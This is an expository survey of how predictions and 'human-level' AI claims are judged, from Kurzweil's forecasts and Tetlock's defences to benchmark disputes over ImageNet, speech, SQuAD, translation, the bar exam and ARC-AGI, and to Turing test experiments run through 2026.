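In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small and so widely embedded. Rennie argued that if smartphones and tablets are enough to make that true, computers had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, since much of his audience may have had such devices in their pockets. Reading the prediction this loosely makes it true but removes its content, as happened with Simon's prediction about computer music.

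### Were the volunteers biased?

The volunteers may have been too hard on Kurzweil. Armstrong told them to give no benefit of the doubt, so an ambiguous statement could not count as true merely because one reading of it was true. He reasoned that a prediction has to be useful in advance, so someone who read and believed it in 1999 should have been able to gain from it. Kurzweil graded by nearly the opposite rule, and some of the gap between his grades and theirs comes from that difference rather than from anyone's prejudice.

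A more serious worry is that volunteers may have marked some predictions false because they didn't know the products existed. Kurzweil knew of wearable displays and translation apps that an ordinary volunteer had perhaps never heard of. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and seeing which verdicts changed, which would separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about what the predictions meant.

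The study favoured Kurzweil in other ways besides the two extra years. The volunteers were told not to penalise trivial predictions, so "computers will get faster" would have counted as true, and people who frequent a futurology forum are unlikely to be hostile to futurists. If the true figure were 86% rather than the volunteers' 42%, about three-quarters of the verdicts that did not favour him would have to be mistaken. Kurzweil himself was hardly a neutral judge. The products he cites as evidence include an e-book reader from his own company and a dictation app from a firm that grew out of his first one.

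The 12-point difference between Armstrong's two groups is harder to interpret, because the Youtopia volunteers could choose which statements to mark and were not told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours. Still, it suggests that 42% is not a precise measurement. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. The poor self-assessment is well supported, but "acceptable forecaster" is a guess, because nobody has established how many of the statements a sensible person in 1999 would have got right.

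In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers each graded up to 105 statements. About a quarter of their 3,078 verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about two-thirds were "false" or "weakly false". The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* were clearer about dates. Volunteers were to grade a prediction of a pandemic "in 2018" as false or weakly false, but one "around 2018" as true or weakly true.

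Armstrong also published *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*, which gives the average mark and the spread of marks for each statement. The typical spread was about one step on the five-step scale. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Most of the five concerned virtual reality or projected images, such as the claim that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional pictures. The volunteers disagreed most about the statement that computing was everywhere, so that a student's not having a computer was "rarely an issue". Most of them must have known what schools were like in 2019, so they probably differed over what counts as "everywhere" and "rarely".

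### Tetlock's defences and hindsight

Simon and Kurzweil were defending themselves in familiar ways. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from experts on politics and economics, and went back to many of them when the results were in. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he lists seven defences that they used when their forecasts had failed:

- The conditions on which the forecast depended never came about.
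- Something from outside, which nobody could have foreseen, upset it.
- It very nearly happened.
- It hasn't happened yet, but it will.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to be held to a forecast.
- It was the right mistake to make, because the opposite mistake would have been worse.
- Unlikely things sometimes happen, and this was one of them.

Any of these can be true. Tetlock was suspicious because experts whose forecasts had failed used them much more than experts whose forecasts had succeeded. Experts who had been right seldom volunteered that they had nearly been wrong, although close calls should be about equally common in both groups.

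Simon's "factor of four" and Kurzweil's "essentially correct" are both the fourth defence on Tetlock's list, that the prediction was only wrong about timing. Simon's remark that the expected effort on computer chess never came is the first, that the conditions for the prediction were not met. This excuse would be stronger if the original prediction had depended on that effort, but its only stated condition was that the rules should let computers compete. Kurzweil's treatment of "common" and "embedded" is not on the list. Tetlock had tried to word his questions so that the result would be beyond dispute, which meant his experts had to explain their failures. "Common" is vague enough that someone who uses it in a prediction may never have to admit that the prediction failed.

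Even honest graders may regrade a prediction charitably, because knowing the result changes what people remember. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. Their paper *I Knew It Would Happen* (1975) reports that when the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened. Tetlock found this hindsight bias in his experts too. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) pooled 95 studies and found a modest average effect of about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

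Hindsight can lead graders to read a vague prediction as being about what later happened. Armstrong warned his volunteers about this with an invented prophecy, "Two mighty towers will fall", which seems to describe the attacks of 11 September 2001, but nobody in 1999 could have known from it what to expect. Hindsight can also make a real achievement look inevitable, which contributes to the AI effect. Seirawan admitted that he had expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue quite easily, but in the next paragraph he wrote that there had been "an inevitability about the human's defeat".

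## "Human-level" benchmark results, 2015 to 2026

A benchmark score leaves a grader less room for interpretation than words like "common" or "considerable" do. But a company's claim of "human-level" performance on a benchmark is only as reliable as the human baseline. In most of the cases from 2015 to 2023, other researchers accepted the machine's score but criticized the human one.

### Photographs and telephone calls

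ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its best-known contest, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to, and makes an error if none matches the label. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper by He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, reported an error rate of 4.94%. The human error rate was 5.1%, and the paper's subtitle includes the phrase "Surpassing Human-Level Performance".

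The 5.1% human error rate is one person's score. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2015), who ran the contest, report in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that two annotators took the test. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. If the second annotator had supplied the baseline, machines would have passed it in 2013, when the winning program's error rate was 11.7%. The better annotator's figure is also uncertain, because an observed rate of 5.1% on 1,500 photographs is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 6%. The machine's lead of 0.16 percentage points is therefore too small to show that it was better.

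The organisers attributed 37% of the annotator's errors to fine distinctions between categories, which include 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% to the annotator not realising that the right category was on the list. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general, and that their program still made mistakes on objects any person would recognise.

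Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues tested people more fairly in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). Many of the photographs show several things but have only one label, so experts first identified every acceptable answer. The median of five trained people then beat the best publicly released program by 1.5 percentage points on the original photographs, and by 6.2 points on a newer set collected in the same way. On this measure, the announcement was still false five years later. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues found that the best programs scored above 97% under similar marking, and that nearly half of their remaining apparent mistakes were acceptable answers. By then the claim was probably true, at least for ImageNet.

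Speech recognition went through the same sequence much faster. In October 2016 Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, also at Microsoft, published *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. They tested their system on recorded telephone calls between strangers discussing a set topic (Switchboard) and between friends and relatives (CallHome). For the human baseline, they slipped the calls into the regular workload of a commercial transcription service, where one person typed out each call and a second corrected it. The transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong.

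IBM, a competitor of Microsoft, measured professional transcribers' error rates again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers worked on the same calls, and a fourth checked the results. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. Even the weakest had a rate of 5.6% on Switchboard, still fewer errors than Microsoft's system, so the professionals' lead on that test did not depend on choosing the best of the three.

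IBM had an obvious interest in denying its rival Microsoft the milestone, but it kept the same criterion, parity with professional transcribers, and measured it more carefully. In August 2017, ten months after its first announcement, Microsoft announced a new system with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard. This made the claim true against IBM's stricter baseline for calls between strangers. For calls between friends and relatives, the best transcriber's error rate of 6.8% was still far lower than any machine's.

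### Reading tests

SQuAD is a reading test from Stanford University with questions about Wikipedia passages. Every answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Answers are scored on two measures: exact match, which requires an answer to be identical to one of the reference answers apart from details such as punctuation, and F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer.

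In January 2018 Alibaba announced that machines had surpassed people at reading comprehension. The claim depended on using exact match as the measure, on which Alibaba's system scored 82.44% and one from Microsoft scored 82.65%, against 82.30% for people. On F1, people still led with 91.2%, compared with 88.6% for Alibaba's system and 88.5% for Microsoft's.

Exact match is an odd measure of human reading. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), who created the *SQuAD* test, had several paid online workers answer each question and advised them to spend about 24 seconds on it. They treated one worker's answer as "the human" answer and the others' as the reference answers. Most of the answers marked wrong differed only slightly in the stretch of text chosen, such as "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". A person loses marks for this without having misread anything, while a program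 trained on tens of thousands of such answers can learn where workers usually begin and end them.

There was already evidence that the programs read less well than their SQuAD scores suggested. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang added to each passage a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75% to 36%. The SQuAD scores therefore gave much weaker support than people assumed for the claim that machines could read better than humans.

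In October 2018 Google's language model BERT scored 93.2% on F1, which put a machine ahead of humans on both measures. The Stanford researchers had by then released a second version with more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, to catch programs that give a plausible answer to every question. Machines passed the human score on that version in March 2019.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines how researchers compare humans and programs on tests of natural-language understanding (NLU). It covers SQuAD and SuperGLUE. Several systems had passed the human score of 89.8 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks. The paper reports wrong reference answers, which a program can learn to reproduce but a careful person will contradict. It also reports that researchers often said little about who the human participants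 were, how much they were paid or what instructions they had.

In some tasks, people and machines did not answer the same set of questions. On one yes-or-no reading task in SuperGLUE, the human score of 89% came from 100 questions, while the machines answered all 3,245. That human score has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the best systems' lead of a few points. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that calling the systems "superhuman" was not yet justified. They did not show that people were better, and the systems may well have been ahead on several tasks.

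### Chinese news in English

Microsoft's translation claim of March 2018 was more careful than any of these, because the team defined parity before claiming to have reached it. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue et al.) defines parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores that bilingual judges give to a machine's translations and to a person's. The team used about 2,000 sentences from the news test of an annual translation competition. They thought the competition's own human translations were poor, so they commissioned new ones. Bilingual crowdworkers then compared the translated sentences with the Chinese, one at a time, and scored each from 0 to 100. The best version of the system scored as well as the new human translations.

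Under this definition, careless judges make parity easier to reach, because parity means that their scores show no difference. If the judges all scored at random, any system would reach parity with any translator.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk changed the judges and the unit of text. They showed professional translators an unlabelled pair of translations of the same Chinese text, one human and one by Microsoft's system, and asked which was better in adequacy (whether it conveys the meaning of the Chinese) and in fluency (whether it is good English). The translators compared both single sentences and whole articles.

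| Judgement | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row supports Microsoft. Even professionals had no significant preference when judging the adequacy of single sentences, which is close to what Microsoft had measured. Excluding ties, they chose the human translation in 86 of 189 cases, which put the machine slightly ahead, but chance could easily produce that result. With whole articles, they chose the human translation in 104 of 178 cases, a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. The change from sentences to articles therefore reversed the result on adequacy. The professionals rated the human translation as more fluent in both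 settings, but Microsoft had not asked its judges about fluency separately.

Showing judges whole articles makes a difference because they cannot notice some translation errors from a single sentence. A program that translates one sentence at a time may give the same organisation three different names, each acceptable in its own sentence. Chinese also leaves out many subjects and has no verb tenses, so a translator often needs the previous sentence to know who did something and when.

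Toral, Castilho and colleagues found another problem with the test text in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018). Only half of the Chinese sentences were originally written in Chinese. The rest had been translated from English news stories for the competition, so the system was translating them back into English. This is easier because translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the wording of the original language. The researchers had judges rank the human translation, Microsoft's and one from Google. The human translation was significantly better than Microsoft's for sentences first written in Chinese, but they found no significant difference between the two for sentences first written in English.

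They also compared professional translators with other Chinese speakers as judges. The professionals agreed with each other more and saw a larger gap between the human and machine translations. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the professionals scored about 0.25 and the others 0.13. Both figures are low, which is a reason not to treat any single study of this kind as final. The professionals also found errors in the human translations, so the baseline that Microsoft had matched was weaker than the best human translation.

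Both groups filled gaps in Microsoft's definition rather than changing it. The definition mentioned bilingual judges, and professional translators are bilingual. It did not specify whether judges should see sentences or articles, and the claim was about translating news, which people read as articles. Both groups' choices were closer to ordinary use than Microsoft's had been. Machines have since caught up in some settings. *REBEAL* found that human reference translations no longer rank first in the competition that supplied Microsoft's test, but readers of literary fiction still prefer professional translations.

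### GPT-4 and the bar exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* said that the model had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the test for new lawyers in most American states, and that this put it in about the top 10% of test takers. This claim was later reinterpreted without anyone changing the model's score or testing more people.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to reproduce the percentile and got close to the 90th only with figures from February exams. Many people who take the February exam failed the previous July, and they score much lower than other test-takers. With figures from a July exam, the same 298 points fell below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays among first-time test-takers, and at about the 48th overall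 and the 15th on the essays among those who passed.

The last comparison is the harshest, and it sets a higher bar than OpenAI's claim did, because "test takers" includes people who fail. The 62nd or 69th percentile is a fairer reading of OpenAI's words, since "test takers" also doesn't mean mainly people on their second attempt. Martínez also questioned the essay grading, because the graders had not followed the official procedure, but he confirmed the multiple-choice score. If the score of 298 is right, the result was remarkable regardless of the percentile, because GPT-4 comfortably passed with more points than any state using the exam required.

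### o3 and its computing budget

From 2024, the arguments were increasingly about what the machine had been given. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

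On 20 December 2024 Chollet announced that an unreleased OpenAI model called o3 had scored 75.7% on puzzles it had not seen, and 87.5% with more computing. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run the benchmark, was offering a grand prize for 85%, a threshold o3 passed only with the extra computing. In the cheaper run, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $20 a puzzle. In the other, it made 1,024 attempts and used 172 times as much computing, which ARC Prize later estimated had cost $4,500 a puzzle. Only the cheaper run met the public leaderboard's limit of $10,000 for a whole run. Neither could have won the grand prize, which required entrants to publish their code and use very modest hardware.

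Whether o3's scores of 75.7% in the cheaper run and 87.5% in the more expensive one count as "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the original baseline came from two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people and found an average score of 64.2% on the public evaluation puzzles. The comparison is rough because the puzzle sets differ, but both of o3's scores were probably above the average person's and below those of the original two. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and wrote in the same announcement that he did not think o3 was AGI.

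OpenAI never released that model to the public. It released a different version of o3 in April 2025, which scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium when ARC Prize tested it. Anyone who took the December announcement to describe a forthcoming product would have been misled. OpenAI's public models caught up in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle.

That later score is hard to interpret because models may have been trained on similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes that AI companies have done this on a very large scale, deliberately or not. In a test on the second version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC assigns to each number, such as green for 3, although nobody had told it what the numbers stood for. It must have seen a good deal of ARC material to make that association, so its score is weaker evidence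 of how it handles something new.

### How ARC-AGI-3 defines human performance

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark intended to be harder to prepare for. It consists of small games rather than puzzles, played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and what counts as winning by trial and error. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 others private. Of the private games, 55 form a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models.

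The score measures how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a actions, it scores

S = min(1.15, h / a)².

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and a level it never completes counts as zero. Later levels have more weight. A machine can make up for a slow level by beating the baseline on another, but it cannot score more than 100% on a game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, however much computing the machine does between them.

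To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten completed it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who finished that level, so people who never finished it do not affect the baseline.

This makes the headline comparison at the March 2026 launch easy to misread. The foundation announced that humans could solve 100% of the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The first figure means that at least two people completed each game. The second is an efficiency score, on which an ordinary person would not get 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the estimate is plausible given how the baseline works,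 since a typical tester fails some levels and gets nothing for them.

### Two scores for one model

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and OpenAI's researchers wondered why a model that had solved open problems in mathematics was so bad at simple games.

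OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how two settings in ARC Prize's software affected the model Sol's score. After every action, the software discarded Sol's private reasoning. Sol could see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not the thinking that led to them, so it had to work out the game afresh at each turn. When the record grew too long, the software also dropped the oldest part. The researchers changed both settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it (a feature OpenAI calls compaction). Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

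OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, both from the semi-private games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, which lets it carry forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with the adapter, which made the same two changes that OpenAI's researchers had made for Sol.

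Many readers saw the 99.9% result compared with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard set-up. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch coverage had made this comparison. (A harness is the software around a model.) Scores on the standard set-up still rose enormously, from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

The adapter affected Astra's scores more than the reasoning effort setting did. Across the model's six effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard set-up, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The 96.7% came from the setting called "none", which should produce little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game.

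TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives its score on the standard set-up as 70.3% and includes results for two competitors.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
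| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Which set-up is the right one?

ARC Prize defends the standard set-up as fair because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also says the interface supplies all the information a player needs, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% without an adapter, which gives this some support.

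The foundation also had good reasons to distrust special software. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the games, and then tried these on other games. A harness from Duke University raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. The designers had built their understanding of certain kinds of game into the harness, which didn't help with other kinds. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 99% on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using a harness that had models write each game's rules as a program. They reran low-scoring games with a second model or setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress, because anyone can study those games in advance.

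Unlike these harnesses, OpenAI's adapter contains nothing about the games and uses settings that any developer can turn on and that OpenAI uses in its own products. OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way the company trained and deployed it. The human baseline provides another argument, because the people in San Francisco remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A model that loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only its notes has a handicap that they did not have.

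The adapter's score is therefore the better evidence on the question ARC Prize set out to answer, whether AI can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models and for seeing how much a model relies on the software around it. TNW objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. This objection is weaker because customers can assemble the same system from the features they pay for.

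The original criterion does not specify a set-up. *ARC-AGI-3* says that an AI beats the benchmark when it matches human efficiency on games it sees for the first time, "averaged across all private environments". The paper also says that the official leaderboard would not use a harness, because future AGI systems would not need "task-specific external handholding". This rule excludes the adapter, even though the reason given for it does not apply to the adapter. Strictly, Astra has not met the criterion in any case, because ARC Prize tested it on only the 55 semi-private games and reserves the other 55 for its competition.

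ARC Prize changed its reporting policy when it published Astra's results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of score. This revision is half acceptable by the standard Aguilera Briones proposes. ARC Prize kept the old measure on record beside the new one, but it introduced the new one for results that were already known. OpenAI had at least argued for the change in July, before anyone outside the company knew how Astra would do.

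The dispute would not matter if "human level" meant matching the average tester. Astra beat the average tester with or without the adapter, assuming that tester scores about 48% and does no better on the semi-private games, which are harder. It needed the adapter to match the stricter baseline, which is based on people who completed the level. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this was wrong for the leading models.

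The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, whereas a human tester cost about $13 a game plus a $5 bonus for each game completed. The scoring ignores this difference, as it should under the written rules. A critic who rejected Astra's result because of its price would be adding a condition, though a fair one for somebody deciding whether to use Astra or hire a person.

When ARC Prize reported the results, it repeated its warning from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the world lacks. Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the industry, called the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but also did not accept it as proof. Some executives, however, used Astra's release to announce that AGI had arrived.

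ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The foundation has not withdrawn the old milestone or raised its threshold, although the new test can look like moving the goalposts and the foundation calls the gap it measures "definitionally a moving target". It says that Astra "clears this bar", and the next test will have its own criterion.

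## Language models and the Turing test, 2024 to 2026

By 2023 language models wrote so fluently that some commentators said they had passed the Turing test, although few people had run a controlled test. The largest attempt was "Human or Not?", an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes, then guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot. Players recognised the bots only about 60% of the time. The game's makers announced that the bots had passed, which makes sense only by the 30% threshold used at the Royal Society. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) objects that players had no human partner to compare the bot with, and that some players pretended to be bots.

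Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran the best-known experiments. Their claims became stronger between 2023 and 2026, but their tests also became harder.

### GPT-4 in a two-party test

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) tested many prompts on a public website. With the best one, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA, a therapist program from the 1960s. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) then used a slightly modified version of that prompt in a controlled experiment with hypotheses registered in advance. It recruited 500 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Each judge talked for up to five minutes with one partner, either a person or a program, and then said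 which it was. Judges took real people for humans 67% of the time, GPT-4 54%, the older GPT-3.5 50% and ELIZA 22%, over about 100 games for each kind of partner.

Jones and Bergen had registered a criterion under which a model passed if its score was not significantly different from 50% and ELIZA's was significantly lower. The second condition checked that judges could spot a machine at all. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both met the criterion.

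A 50% threshold means little in a two-party test, because the result depends partly on how readily judges call any partner human. A judge who always does so will be fooled by every machine. A better measure of whether judges can tell people from machines is how far their verdicts on the two differ. Jones and Bergen's judges called 67% of people human and 54% of GPT-4 partners human, a statistically significant difference of 13 percentage points. If half the partners had been people and half GPT-4, judges would have been right in (67 + 46) / 2 = 56.5% of games. They could therefore distinguish GPT-4 from a human, though not well, which contradicts the paper's title. The threshold was lenient, but Jones and Bergen had chosen it before they saw the data, so they did not relax the standard afterward.

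Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) published a longer version under the same title. They added an experiment with undergraduates in which a later model, GPT-4o, scored 77% with the same prompt and real people scored 71%. This result fits the title much better. Their main claim in the first version was that the results were the first robust demonstration that a machine passes a two-party test. In the longer version, they qualified this claim by adding "on some interpretations".

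Rahimov and colleagues showed how much results depend on the test's format by testing one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two ways. In the simple test, judges chatted for two minutes with a single partner, which was always the model. With instructions to make typos, hesitate and tell personal anecdotes, the model fooled 23 of 41 judges, or 56%, slightly above GPT-4's earlier result. In the harder test, judges talked with the model and a person at the same time for five minutes. The judge and the person both earned a bonus if the judge identified the partners correctly, and a quiz screened out people who had not understood the task. With the same instructions, the model fooled 9 of 31 judges, or 29%. Without them, it fooled 32% of judges in the simple test and 7% in the harder one.

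The researchers changed the format, the time and the pay at once, so nobody can tell from this experiment which changes helped the judges. But a model far weaker than GPT-4 can evidently score above 50% in a short two-party test.

### A person and a machine side by side

In a three-party test, 50% has a clear meaning, because the judge knows that exactly one partner is a machine, and a general tendency to trust or suspect favours neither. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human partner. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen for up to five minutes and then picked the human. The two groups played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages, about four from each side.

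The two main models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each played some games with a plain prompt, which explained the rules, supplied recent news and told the model to convince the judge that it was human. In other games it had a persona prompt, which also told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. ELIZA and GPT-4o with the plain prompt served as weaker comparisons. The machines' win rates were as follows.

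| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked as the human over the real person nearly three times in four, and significantly more than half the time in both groups. Undergraduates were right about LLaMa more often than not, while Prolific participants were usually wrong, a difference the overall figure doesn't show. The undergraduates may have had an advantage because they could ask each other about campus life. With the plain prompt, both models lost most of their games. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although in an earlier test using the easier two-party format, judges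 had taken GPT-4o with a persona for a human more often than they took real people for human.

Jones and Bergen registered and ran a replication with 15-minute games to answer the objection that five minutes is too short. It had 205 participants from Prolific and 396 games, and a typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%. ELIZA won 17%. The researchers conclude that time pressure did not explain the models' success.

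The models still passed, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56% in the longer ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. LLaMa's overall five-minute figure was also 56%, but only because it included undergraduates. Chance could explain either drop, though both are in the direction one would expect if longer conversations make machines easier to spot.

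The paper appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on 19 May 2026. In it, Jones and Bergen write that no earlier system had passed the Turing test, so they no longer counted their two-party result from 2024 as passing the full test. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, was more careful than Reading's in 2014. It mentioned the persona prompt near the top, and the researchers had released their data and transcripts. But it also called the study the first to rigorously test language models with the method Turing created in 1950. That is doubtful, because another group had already run a three-party test and reported the opposite result.

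### GPT-4-Turbo and the man-woman game

Temtsin and colleagues first circulated their study in 2025 and revised it in August 2026. They tested GPT-4-Turbo in 37 games with no time limit and ran 37 man-woman games for comparison. Judges mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human once, so its true win rate was very probably below 15%, and it would also have failed by a threshold of 30% or 50%.

GPT-4-Turbo's win rate of 3% and GPT-4.5's of 73% came from tests with different prompts, and OpenAI released GPT-4-Turbo more than a year before GPT-4.5. The model most similar to GPT-4-Turbo in the study by Jones and Bergen is its successor GPT-4o, which won 21% of games with the plain prompt. The difference left to attribute to the test conditions is therefore closer to 18 points than to 70, and part of it may also come from the models and prompts.

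Time is one likely reason for the rest of the difference. Temtsin's judges could ask questions until they were satisfied, whereas a typical judge in the five-minute games sent each partner about four messages. The judges' effort may be another reason. Rahimov and colleagues think it suspicious that nearly a quarter of Jones and Bergen's judges preferred ELIZA to a human. They blame the lack of a quiz or a bonus, and confusion from switching between judge and human partner. Temtsin's study had no quiz or bonus either, so their absence cannot explain why its judges did so much better. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA won some games because judges thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

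The scoring also differs, but the difference matters less for these two models than it might seem. GPT-4-Turbo failed by every fixed threshold in use. GPT-4.5, at 73%, would pass Turing's comparison unless men posing as women fool judges more often than that.

### Thirty-six games in Finland

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026, giving it a persona and setting no time limit. They expected it to fail because language models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each of the 36 people who completed the experiment judged one game while serving as the human partner in another. Judges asked at least three questions and saw the person's and the machine's answers together. Games took between 30 and 100 minutes. In their final verdicts, 17 judges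 (47%) were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

The researchers scored a correct verdict as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an undecided one as 0, which gave an average of (17 − 16) / 36 ≈ 0.03. They had registered in advance that the model would pass if the average did not differ significantly from zero, the score expected from guessing. The difference was not significant, so they announced that the model had passed.

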